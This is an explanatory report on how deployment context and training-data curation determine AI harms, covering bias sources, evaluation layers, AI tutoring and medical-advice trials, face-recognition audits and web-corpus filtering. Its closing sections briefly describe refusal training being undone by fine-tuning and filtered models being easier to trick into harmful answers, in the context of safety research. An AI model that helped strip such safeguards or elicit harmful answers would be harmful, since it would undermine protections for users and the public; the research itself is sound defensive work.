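# How deployment context and data choices determine the harms of an AI model

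## What does it mean for harm to depend on more than the model?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that turns an input into a prediction, a text or an action, and that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to flag patients at risk, and many people use them to answer questions. When a model does harm, the cause may be the program itself, the examples its makers chose, the score someone set as the threshold for acting, or a use that nobody planned for. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, records a consensus among the participants that the degree of harm depends on context. In one of their examples, the same water spill by a robot does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of a person who needs assistance.

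### Models, systems and settings

People often talk about an AI model and the product around it as if they were the same thing. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched academic papers, laws and technical standards for definitions of models and systems, and found that the boundary between them was often ambiguous. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the specification of how to compute with them). Under their definition, a system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that joins the parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access.

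This boundary gives the phrase "the same model" an exact meaning. Rewriting the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's words) or connecting a different database does not change the model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, changes the parameters and so produces a different model. Filters are harder to classify because some are themselves trained models. The distinction can matter in court. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of the application AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court found the developers at fault, not the underlying model, because components of their system had elicited the output.

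The developer trains the model, and the deployer uses it in a particular setting. In Article 3 of the EU AI Act, the nearest term to developer is "provider", and a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for private non-professional use. One company can be both. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool is only a deployer, but it controls most of the deployment context: who uses the system, on whom, for what purpose, in which workflow and with what checks.

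An example from *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) introduces the remaining terms. An imaginary team building a loan-approval system collects records of past applicants' incomes, debts and occupations. It picks a target, the quantity the model should learn to predict, such as whether each person repaid an earlier loan. Training then adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions come close to the recorded answers. The team tests the model on records it held back from training and summarizes the result in a metric, such as the share of correct predictions. Applicants and lenders might prefer different metrics, since a wrongful refusal hurts the applicant and a bad loan hurts the lender. The model outputs a score between 0 and 1, so someone has to set a threshold, the score above which a prediction triggers an action.

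In this example, the bank wants to know whether this applicant will repay this loan. Repayment of an earlier loan is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for that. Next year's applicants also may not resemble the people in the records.

### Unfair outcomes and unsafe outcomes

Unfair outcomes are errors or burdens that fall unequally on different people, while unsafe outcomes are injuries, losses and misuse. A loan model that rejects creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men is unfair, though it injures nobody. A diagnostic model that misses heart attacks equally often in both sexes is unsafe for everyone but not unfair. If it misses them more often in women, it is both unfair and unsafe.

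Suresh and Guttag adopt a distinction between two kinds of unfairness: allocative harm, where people lose an opportunity or resource such as a loan or job, and representational harm, where a system stigmatises or stereotypes a group. *Bias in the Machine?*, by the ethicist Arriagada-Bruneau (2026), separates bias, a deviation from accuracy or neutrality, from unfairness, a moral judgement that some disadvantage is unjust. An auditor can measure a gap in error rates, but calling it unfair requires a further argument about what the people concerned are owed.

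The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes both death or grave damage to health and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Research communities separate these kinds of harm. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a survey of AI research, places discrimination, privacy loss and unaccountable decisions under "AI ethics", and misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk from highly capable systems under "AI safety". The survey uses this narrow meaning of safety because the companies building the most advanced models do, and it acknowledges that the definition partly determines in advance how research on race will be classified. The division makes it easy to overlook that the same mechanism, such as a badly chosen target, can produce an unfair result in one setting and an injury in another.

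### Seven sources of harm

Suresh and Guttag sorted the origins of harm into six categories in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019) and into seven in the 2021 version. They call each category a "bias", though they admit the word is overloaded. The examples below are invented.

Historical bias arises when the data accurately describe a world that is already unequal. For example, an image generator trained on a representative sample of photographs of company directors, most of them men, might draw a man whenever a user asks for a director. Representation bias arises when the data contain too few examples of a group the system will be used with. A dictation program trained on recordings of adults might garble the speech of seven-year-olds when a primary school uses it. Measurement bias arises when the data rely on a poor proxy, or on one that works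 differently for different groups. If a city trains a model to find damaged roads from residents' complaints, the model might miss damage on streets where people seldom phone the council.

The next two sources of harm arise during modelling. Aggregation bias appears when one model serves groups for whom the same input means different things. For example, a resting pulse of 45 may be a warning sign in a frail patient but is normal in an endurance athlete. Learning bias appears when a technical choice widens a gap in performance. If a team compresses a plant-identification model to fit on a phone, the smaller version may stay accurate on common species but become less accurate on rare ones, including a poisonous berry.

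Evaluation bias arises when test data do not represent the people or cases the system will serve. If 2 per cent of the sentences in a translation test are in a regional dialect, a model that gets all of them wrong and the rest right still scores 98 per cent. Deployment bias is a mismatch between the problem a model was built to solve and the way people use it. An example would be a landlord deciding which tenants to refuse by using scores from a model that a charity commissioned to find tenants who may need help with the rent.

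Suresh and Guttag object to the common explanation that "the data is biased" because it does not tell anyone what to do next. They give a hypothetical example of two colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men, adds more records of women who had heart attacks, and sees the model improve. Her co-worker finds that his hiring model rates women as less suitable, adds more women's résumés, and sees no change. The medical model had too few examples of women who had heart attacks. The hiring model had learned from human assessors' ratings of candidates, and the new résumés came with the same kind of ratings.

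We can use notation to explain why the same remedy worked in one case but failed in another. X and Y stand for what the team would like to know about everyone in the population, such as each candidate's real qualifications (X) and suitability (Y).

- A sampling step, *s*, selects the people who end up in the data.
- Measurement steps, *r* and *t*, turn X and Y into recorded proxies, X′ and Y′.
- Training produces a function, *f*, that predicts Y′ from X′.
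- An evaluation step, *k*, computes the metric.
- In use, a person or institution combines the model's output with other information, *z*, to reach a decision: *d* = *h*(*f*(*x*), *z*).

Collecting more data changes only *s*. It helped the medical researcher because her problem was in *s*. It didn't help the hiring model, whose problem was in *t*, because every additional résumé passed through the same *t*. Historical bias is in X and Y, so more of the same data doesn't remove it, although a team can sometimes counter it by over-sampling some cases. Deployment bias arises in *h*, so changing the training data may not affect it.

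The seven categories overlap, as Suresh and Guttag say, and real cases often involve several. Arriagada-Bruneau has a more basic concern, which she calls the isolationist problem. Work in this field tends to treat bias as a discrete flaw that engineers can find and remove, when it also belongs to institutions and their history. A diagram of the pipeline could encourage that habit, but two of the seven sources, historical and deployment bias, arise outside the software, and Suresh and Guttag deliberately publish no checklist of fixes. They also leave open the possibility that a system should not be used at all.

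### Three layers of evaluation

An investigator can know where a fault enters without knowing where its effects will show. The 2023 Google DeepMind paper *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues) distinguishes three layers at which to look for them, each of which includes more context than the one before.

At the capability layer, evaluators test a system and its parts in isolation, examining its outputs, its error rate and the contents of its training data. At the human interaction layer, they study people using the system to learn whether it works for them, for whom it works badly, and whether they trust it too much. The systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment. In the case of misinformation, a capability test can measure how often a system produces false statements, but whether anybody believes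 them depends on who is reading, in what application, and whether a label marks the text as synthetic. Whether false statements then damage public knowledge depends on factors such as norms for sharing information and whether there are institutions that check facts.

Work on all three layers can go on at the same time, and the layers affect each other. A capability test of the primary school's dictation program would show a high error rate for children. In the classroom, the same fault might lead pupils to give up on the tool, and across a school system it might widen the gap between those who can use it and those who cannot. Effects also run in the other direction, because the opinions of the people who label training data shape what later models do.

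Weidinger and colleagues found that most safety evaluations of generative systems available in October 2023 were at the capability layer. Two years later, *Safe for Whom?* (2025) still described most safety evaluations as tests of models without regard to deployment context. Weidinger and colleagues consider such tests necessary but insufficient, because context helps determine whether a capability causes harm. Some researchers go further and claim that safety is not a property of models at all.

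### Varying one factor at a time

If data, targets, thresholds, users and institutions all contribute to harm, the basic way to separate their contributions is to vary one factor, hold the others fixed, and see how the harm changes. Comparing a hospital that uses a model with one that does not is rarely enough, because the two probably also differ in patients, staff and money.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether deployment context changes a model's answers. They had five large language models (models that produce text) choose between pairs of countries on six questions, such as which has "better vibes" and which has the higher life expectancy. Without changing the models, they posed each question on its own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script. With 15 countries and 20 repetitions, each model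 received 126,000 prompts. For each model and question, the team compared the answers between every pair of these five contexts. Of the 300 comparisons, 111 showed a significant difference at the 5 per cent level, where chance alone would produce about 15.

Language models vary their answers even when the task stays the same, so for comparison Trhlik and colleagues also reworded the prompts and changed the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness enters the choice of words. Both had far smaller effects than changing the task. This is good evidence that context alters what an unchanged model puts out, but only at the capability layer, since nobody read the articles or acted on them. A video script also differs from a news article in formality, audience and point of view all at once, and the experiment cannot show which of these differences caused the effect.

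Another weakness of the rule is that the effect of one factor can depend on another. Suppose an alarm warns nurses when a patient is likely to fall. Lowering its threshold prevents more falls on a well-staffed ward, but on a short-staffed ward it produces alarms that nobody has time to answer. An experimenter who varied the threshold only on the first ward would report a benefit that does not occur on the second. Testing the combinations, here two thresholds at two staffing levels, would reveal the difference, but it takes more work and soon becomes unmanageable as the number of factors grows.

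Some factors are easy to vary. Anyone who has a model's stored scores and the true outcomes can recalculate its errors at every possible threshold without a new trial. Deployers can change prompts, filters and interfaces, and can randomly assign staff to work with or without a model's advice. Training data and targets are harder to vary because each change requires training another model, which is very expensive for the largest models. Outsiders usually cannot do this, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many developers disclose little about their training data.

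Researchers can study other factors only by observing them. They can't change a country's history, its laws or the base rate of a disease (the share of people who have it), although they can build a test set with a different base rate. They also can't ethically expose people to serious injury to see what happens. Some effects appear only after long use or at very large scale, and Weidinger and colleagues accept that a system's direct impacts on society may not be known until after its release. In these cases, researchers compare different places, or the same place before and after a change, and have to argue that nothing else important differed.

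## Can the same model help in one deployment and harm in another?

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment at a high school in Turkey, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). The researchers built two mathematics tutors on the same large language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, and gave each tutor different instructions. Students who practised with the plainer tutor did worse on a later exam than students who had no AI. Students who used the other tutor showed almost no such loss.

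### Two tutors built on GPT-4

The experiment ran in the autumn of 2023 in about fifty classes, with nearly 1,000 students in the 9th, 10th and 11th grades. Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic on the board, as in an ordinary lesson. The students then worked on practice problems and sat a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had just practised. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with no AI, a plain AI chat, or an AI tutor that gave hints. The three conditions differed only in the practice period.

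The plain chat, GPT Base, worked much like ChatGPT. Its prompt contained the problem and instructions for GPT-4 to help the student solve it and to follow the student's instructions. GPT Tutor had the same chat window but a much longer prompt, under which GPT-4 had to ask for the student's own work before helping, reveal as little as possible at first, and never give a full solution. The working-paper version of the study, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reproduces both prompts for a problem about parallel lines. The tutor's prompt includes a four-step solution and a warning about a likely mistake, reading the slope as 2 when it is 2/3.

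On the practice problems, students without AI averaged 28 points out of 100. The plain chat raised scores by about 14 points (48 per cent), and the tutor raised them by 36 points (127 per cent). On the exam, students who had practised without AI averaged 32 points. The plain-chat group scored about 5 points lower, the 17 per cent loss that the study is known for. The tutor group scored almost the same as those who had practised without AI.

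These estimates are fairly rough. The standard errors in the paper imply that the plain chat's true effect could be a loss of about 3 to 30 per cent, and the tutor's could range from a 9 per cent loss to a 7 per cent gain. So there is good evidence that the plain chat did harm and that the tutor removed most or all of that harm, but no evidence that the tutor helped students learn more than a textbook would have. The exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment doesn't show what the students remembered a month later.

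Students with the plain chat did not realize they had learned less, and those with the tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam. A school that judged the two products by practice scores or a satisfaction survey would have approved both.

### Why the plain chat did harm

Students might have learned GPT-4's mistakes, or they might have let it do the work and learned very little. To find out how often it was wrong, Bastani and colleagues sent it the plain-chat students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. GPT-4 answered correctly 51 per cent of the time.

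If its mistakes had taught students bad methods, students should have done worst on the exam problems whose practice versions GPT-4 got wrong. Its faulty reasoning did lower their practice scores on those problems, but Bastani and colleagues found no evidence that it lowered scores on the matching exam problems. Arithmetic slips hurt practice scores about as much as faulty reasoning did, although students should find a slip in arithmetic much easier to catch. Both results suggest that students were copying. (The evidence on slips is less tidy, because they had a weak negative association with exam scores too.)

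The message logs are consistent with this explanation. Students with the plain chat mostly asked for the answer. Students with the tutor sent more messages, and over the four sessions they increasingly offered their own attempts or asked for help with a step. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the plain chat as a "crutch" during practice and had not built up the skill when they had to take the exam without it.

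The tutor's prompt differed from the plain one in two ways, so the hints alone may not explain the different results. It included the rule against giving answers, and it also included correct solutions and lists of common mistakes that teachers had written for each problem. These notes would have made GPT-4 more accurate even without the rule. Separating the two effects would take two more groups of students, one with hints but no notes and one with notes but no rule. Bastani and colleagues attribute the tutor's extra gain in practice scores to the teachers' notes. The rule probably explains more of the exam result, since wrong answers do not seem to have caused the loss, but this is an inference.

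Whichever change mattered more, both altered the system and not the model, which was GPT-4 throughout. The safer version took more work because the teachers had to prepare material for every problem.

### Medical advice with a person in between

In the Turkish experiment, the students' habits caused much of the harm. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured more directly how much results depend on the user. They compared how well models did when given a complete description of a medical case with how well members of the public did using the same models.

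Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions worth considering. The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine they were the patient. Each participant either received help from one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or joined a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service site.

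When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. The control group did better than these users, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent of cases. Their users did so in fewer than 44.2 per cent, about the same as the control group.

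Some of the gap between models and users may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, so a model that listed several conditions had an advantage over participants, who named only 1.33 on average. The comparison between people with and without models is more reliable, and it is the one that matters to someone deciding whether to consult a chatbot.

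In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, far less often than when they had the whole scenario, because users left out information. Of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. One participant, whose scenario was about gallstones, never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

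Users also left some correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were right. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7 per cent were right, so users chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, a detail a doctor would have asked about.

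This study measured volunteers' wrong answers about invented cases, not injuries to patients. Real patients might describe their own pain more fully than a volunteer describes a stranger's, or they might be too frightened to describe it well. The volunteers were also lay people, whereas trials in Kenyan clinics have given a model to clinicians, who know which symptoms to report.

### Do these results apply to newer models?

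Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the ones people use. The researchers expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but were unsure whether real users would benefit.

Better medical knowledge alone could not have changed the main result much. Given the full facts, the models already named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time, so a perfect model would have gained only about five points. There was more room for improvement in choosing a course of action, but users would probably gain most from a model that asked when the pain started before offering an opinion, then gave one clear recommendation. A developer could train a model to do this, and a deployer could ask for it in a system prompt. The figure of 34.5 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how people fare with a chatbot in late 2026,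 and measuring that would take a new trial with real users. The study does show that a model can do very well on complete cases while the people who rely on it do no better than people with a search engine.

A current model would make far fewer mistakes on school mathematics than GPT-4 did in the Turkish study, so students who copied from it would get better practice scores. But if copying caused the lower exam scores, a more accurate model in the same plain chat might do just as much harm, or more, because students would have even less reason to check its answers.

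### Three tutoring trials with different results

Three randomised trials that reported results in 2026 tested newer AI tutors, and two of them followed students for months. One found a clear gain, one a small gain and one a loss. The researchers give their results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 SD would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

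Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Half of the 48 mathematics classes used Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini app, in half of their lessons for eight weeks. After a day of training, teachers set the objectives, wrote the opening prompts, paired students at shared devices and led a discussion afterwards. Scores in these classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other classes, and students who started stronger gained more. Google was testing its own product, though an outside company wrote and administered the tests. Google says the intervention was "not a technological fix" and that the teachers' contribution was as essential as Gemini's.

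*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the Khan Academy practice website. For two years, randomly chosen grades in 18 Tennessee middle schools used the website and the tutor in daily remedial mathematics sessions. Like GPT Tutor, Khanmigo gives hints and withholds answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, about what would be expected from Khan Academy without the AI.

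The likely reason is that students rarely used the tutor. Almost all tried it, but in the second year the median student sent it a message in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open by default, with no detectable change in how much students wrote to it. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news organisation, that the technology was ready for a keen student but that most students did not use it that way.

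*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at a large public university in the United States. The trial randomly assigned 30 instructors, who taught 2,379 students, either to have an assistant based on GPT-4o on their course websites or to teach as usual. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had the assistant. Across all courses, they were 0.29 SD lower, a difference that was not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Students with access also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. About 74 per cent of their requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1 per cent were for feedback on their own work.

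This looks like another case of students using AI as a crutch, but Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15 per cent of the students with access ever opened the assistant. If they accounted for the whole 0.29 SD drop, they would have had to lose nearly two standard deviations on average, enough to move a middling student almost to the bottom of the class, which is hard to believe. The offer of the tool may have changed how instructors taught or how whole classes behaved, or the two groups of instructors may have differed by chance, which is a real risk with only 30 of them. The assistant also did little tutoring, because it gave direct answers by default and only two instructors had its tutoring mode switched on at the end of the term.

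| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | US university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Google | Oreopoulos and Low | Liu and colleagues |
| Tutor | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Gemini 3.0 Pro | Khanmigo | Assistant based on GPT-4o |
| Students | Grades 7 and 8 | Grades 6 to 8, behind in mathematics | Undergraduates in many subjects |
| Use | In pairs, in lessons planned around it | Individually, when a student chose to ask | Whenever a student chose to |
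| Comparison group | Ordinary lessons | Remedial lessons, often with other software | Same or similar courses without the assistant |
| Measure | Mathematics test made for the trial | District's standard mathematics test | Final course grade |
| Effect | +0.26 SD after eight weeks | +0.06 to +0.08 SD per school year | −0.37 SD in the same course, −0.29 SD overall |

These results fit the idea that the setting determines how a tutor affects students. Students gained most where teachers built lessons around the model and everyone used it, gained little where they had to ask for help, and did worse where most ignored the model and the rest used it to look things up.

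Other differences between the trials could also explain this ranking. The Gemini models are newer than GPT-4o and may have taught better because they are better models. Younger students may benefit more than undergraduates. The comparison groups also differed. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, while control classes in 14 of the 18 Tennessee schools used their own practice software. A final grade, unlike a standard test, reflects coursework and an instructor's marking habits. Even within the Sierra Leone trial, Google replaced the model after six weeks. With three trials and at least five differences between them, nobody can work out how much each difference contributed.

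Other studies rule out some of the simpler explanations. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 SD, measured mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams, so undergraduates can evidently benefit. In *StudentBench* (2026), researchers randomly assigned students to one of several AI tutors, a human tutor or no tutor. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains on material from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Those students had accepted an invitation to be tutored, while most of the children in Tennessee had not, which suggests that the weak result in Tennessee had more to do with use of the chatbot than with what a chatbot can teach.

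*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis that pooled the results of many studies, found no significant difference in learning between older and newer versions of ChatGPT. It also found none between disciplines, types of task or lengths of use, which gives little support to the idea that context explains everything. But categories this broad could hide real differences, since a chemistry course can use a chatbot either as a tutor or just to get answers.

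A better approach is to randomise the AI and its surroundings separately. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) did this with more than 6,000 students in one Tennessee district. Some students were randomly assigned AI help on a practice website, while others had the website's ordinary support. Within each group, some were randomly required to show mastery before moving on. AI help made students more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake. On a test a week later, the mastery rule made no difference by itself, and the most promising results came from students who had both the rule and the AI. Their gains were concentrated on material they had practised and were only marginally significant, so they could still be due to chance. But all the students used the same website in the same district, and differences in age, country or exam cannot explain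 the result.

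## How does the choice of training data change the harms a model can cause?

Changing the training data produces a different model, whereas rewriting a prompt or redesigning a lesson does not. Everyone who deploys the new model is affected by the change, usually without having had any say in it. Data curation is the work of choosing, filtering, labelling and weighting the examples a model learns from. Careful curation can remove knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, but when curation is done poorly, it can omit examples of the people a system will be used on. The examples also affect how a model behaves in situations that none of them describe.

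### Missing faces

The best-known evidence about people missing from data comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ offered these programs in 2017. Buolamwini and Gebru found that 79.6 per cent of the people in one collection of photographs used for testing face analysis had lighter skin, as did 86.2 per cent in another. They therefore built a new test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person a skin type on a six-point scale, and they counted the three darkest types as "darker".

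All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates from 20.8 per cent (Microsoft) to 34.7 per cent (IBM). For lighter-skinned men, the error rate never exceeded 0.8 per cent. A customer who saw only IBM's overall error rate, 12.1 per cent, could not have known about this gap, and the older test sets would have hidden even more of it. In one, only 4.4 per cent of the people were darker-skinned women. If IBM's error rate for each group stayed the same, its overall error rate on that mix of people would be about 5 per cent.

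Training data was probably the main cause of the gap, but the audit could not establish this because none of the companies said what they had trained on. Picture quality was not the main cause, although the portraits from African parliaments tended to have lower resolution than the European ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were comparable in quality to the European ones and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's program made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 23.8 per cent of darker-skinned women.

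Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, ran a similar test in October 2019 with photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of sex and lighter or darker skin. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.5 points for Amazon, which a second audit had covered. It was 19.1 points for Clarifai, which had not been publicly audited. Microsoft and Amazon had released new versions after the audits, which suggests that the original gaps were avoidable.

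The improvement was narrow, however, and the companies may have fixed only the task that auditors had publicly criticized. When Raji and colleagues had the same companies' programs estimate people's ages, counting any answer within eight years as correct, the accuracy gap was about 29 percentage points at both Microsoft and Amazon. The programs were again least accurate for darker-skinned women.

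Many face datasets still include few dark-skinned people. *TrustSkin* (Cabanas, Pedro and Mery, 2025) reports that only about 2 per cent of the faces in AffectNet, a dataset for training models to recognise facial expressions, had dark skin. The share of expressions that a model detected in tests on AffectNet differed by up to 11 percentage points between skin tones. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) describes an audit of several widely used face datasets on a ten-tone scale. None had a substantial share of the five darkest tones, including the datasets built to test fairness. A trained model estimated the skin tones, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the skew is large.

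### Does balanced training data remove the gap?

If under-representation causes the errors, adding the missing people to the training data should remove them. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, tested this on face verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Programs are usually less accurate at this task for women. They made seven training sets from each of two large collections of faces, varying the proportions of men and women. They trained the same kind of neural network on each set with three different training objectives, for a total of 42 training runs, and tested the resulting models on three other collections.

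The table gives one series of results, for white people in a test collection called MORPH. All five training sets had the same numbers of people and images. Each figure is the percentage of matching pairs the program recognised, at a threshold where it would wrongly match about one in 100,000 pairs of strangers.

| Women in the training set | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76.9 | 90.5 |
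| 75% | 93.1 | 89.4 |
| 50% | 94.5 | 88.7 |
| 25% | 95.2 | 86.3 |
| None | 96.1 | 81.5 |

Accuracy for a group fell sharply when the training set left that group out entirely. Accuracy for men dropped by 16 points when the share of women in the training set rose from 75 to 100 per cent. But across the whole experiment, balanced training data did not produce equal accuracy. In this series, an even split left accuracy almost six points lower for women than for men, and accuracy was higher for women only when the training set contained no men. The gap was smallest with 75 per cent women, while average accuracy was highest with an even split.

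Hair seems to explain much of the remaining difference in accuracy between men and women. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) reports that the gap largely disappeared when the test photographs of men and women showed the same amount of face. Training on a balanced set gave no consistent improvement. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) tested three face-verification models on a new set of 10,318 images of 1,981 people, who had all agreed to this use and described themselves. The models were less accurate for people who used the pronouns "she/her", and the researchers traced the difference to greater variety in hairstyles. They suggest that developers could make models handle changes of hairstyle better instead of collecting more photographs of women.

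These results show why a gap in error rates is weak evidence of a gap in the training data. They do not refute *Gender Shades*, which audited a different task and found the largest errors for women with darker skin, whereas Albiero and colleagues varied only the proportion of women. In *FRTE Demographics*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face-recognition programs from many companies, separates two kinds of error. Failures to match two photographs of the same person depend strongly on image quality, such as poor lighting on dark skin. False matches between different people vary across groups even in good photographs, and under-representation in the training images can be a cause. A deployer could reduce failed matches with better lighting, but reducing false matches requires work on the model or a stricter threshold. False matches are also more dangerous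 when police use a match to pick a suspect, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026.

Test sets can also give conflicting results. Xiang and colleagues found that person-detection models were more accurate for people with darker skin on their own image collection, but more accurate for people with lighter skin on another, FACET. Differences in pose and in how much of the body was visible confounded the comparison. When they looked only at images showing most of the body, they found no significant difference between skin tones for one of the models.

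### What a word filter removed from the web

The makers of large language models rarely choose individual training examples. They start with text copied from a large part of the public web and use automatic filters to discard what they don't want. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined what one such filter removed in creating the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which Google used to train its T5 model. The filter deleted every document that contained any word on a list of "dirty" or "naughty" words.

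Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 with and without this blocklist, and found that it cut the dataset from 395 million documents to 365 million. It removed about 8 per cent of the documents but 21 per cent of the text, so the deleted documents must have been longer on average. Long documents have more chances to contain a listed word. The team sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31 per cent of the documents, were mainly sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law and politics.

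To find out whose English the blocklist filter removed, the researchers estimated the dialect of each document using a model trained on 60 million tweets. The filter removed 42 per cent of the documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those in white-aligned English. It was also more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation than mentions of race or ethnicity. The researchers read 50 of the documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22 per cent of the "lesbian" documents and 36 per cent of the "gay" ones to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or relationships. The rest, which made up most of this small sample, were the kind of document the filter was meant to remove.

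The blocklist removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English, but it was not the main reason that C4 contains so little of the dialect. The dialect accounted for 0.07 per cent of documents after filtering and, judging from the deletion rates, would have accounted for only about 0.1 per cent without the blocklist. Most of the shortage must come from earlier processing steps, from what people publish on the web, or from the model used to identify the dialect, which was trained on tweets and may not recognise it in longer, more formal writing.

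Some of those earlier steps were filters for quality, and they deleted far more text than the blocklist did. A language detector had classed 1.1 billion documents as English. Rules that dropped lines without a final punctuation mark, pages with fewer than five sentences and other unwanted text cut these to 395 million, and the blocklist then removed another 30 million. A language detector or a punctuation rule could easily affect some dialects more than others, but Dodge and colleagues measured the unequal effect of the blocklist only. They expected models trained on C4 to work badly on text by and about minorities, which is plausible, but they trained no new models to test this.

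Few outsiders can repeat this kind of audit on newer models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material out of their training data, but none had said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the results.

Filtering toxic text out of training data does not always make a model safer. O'Brien and colleagues describe two experiments from 2025, one by Maini and colleagues and one by Li and colleagues. Both teams trained some models on text with toxic or harmful material removed and others on unfiltered text, then trained them further to refuse harmful requests. The filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than the unfiltered ones. Both teams suggest that a model may need exposure to harmful behaviour in training to recognise and avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues ran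 their own attacks on Maini and colleagues' models and found that filtering did not consistently make them harder to corrupt by fine-tuning.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues had more success with a different target. They asked whether leaving text about dangerous biology out of the training data keeps a model from learning about it. The question matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. A developer can train a finished model to refuse dangerous questions, but other people can usually undo that training with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Leaving the knowledge out from the start should be harder to undo.

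Their filter had two stages. The first used a blocklist, as C4 did. Its entries were technical terms that another language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific papers on risky biology. A document with two or more of these terms went on to the second stage, where a small trained classifier classified its content as hazardous or not. Running the filter took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model.

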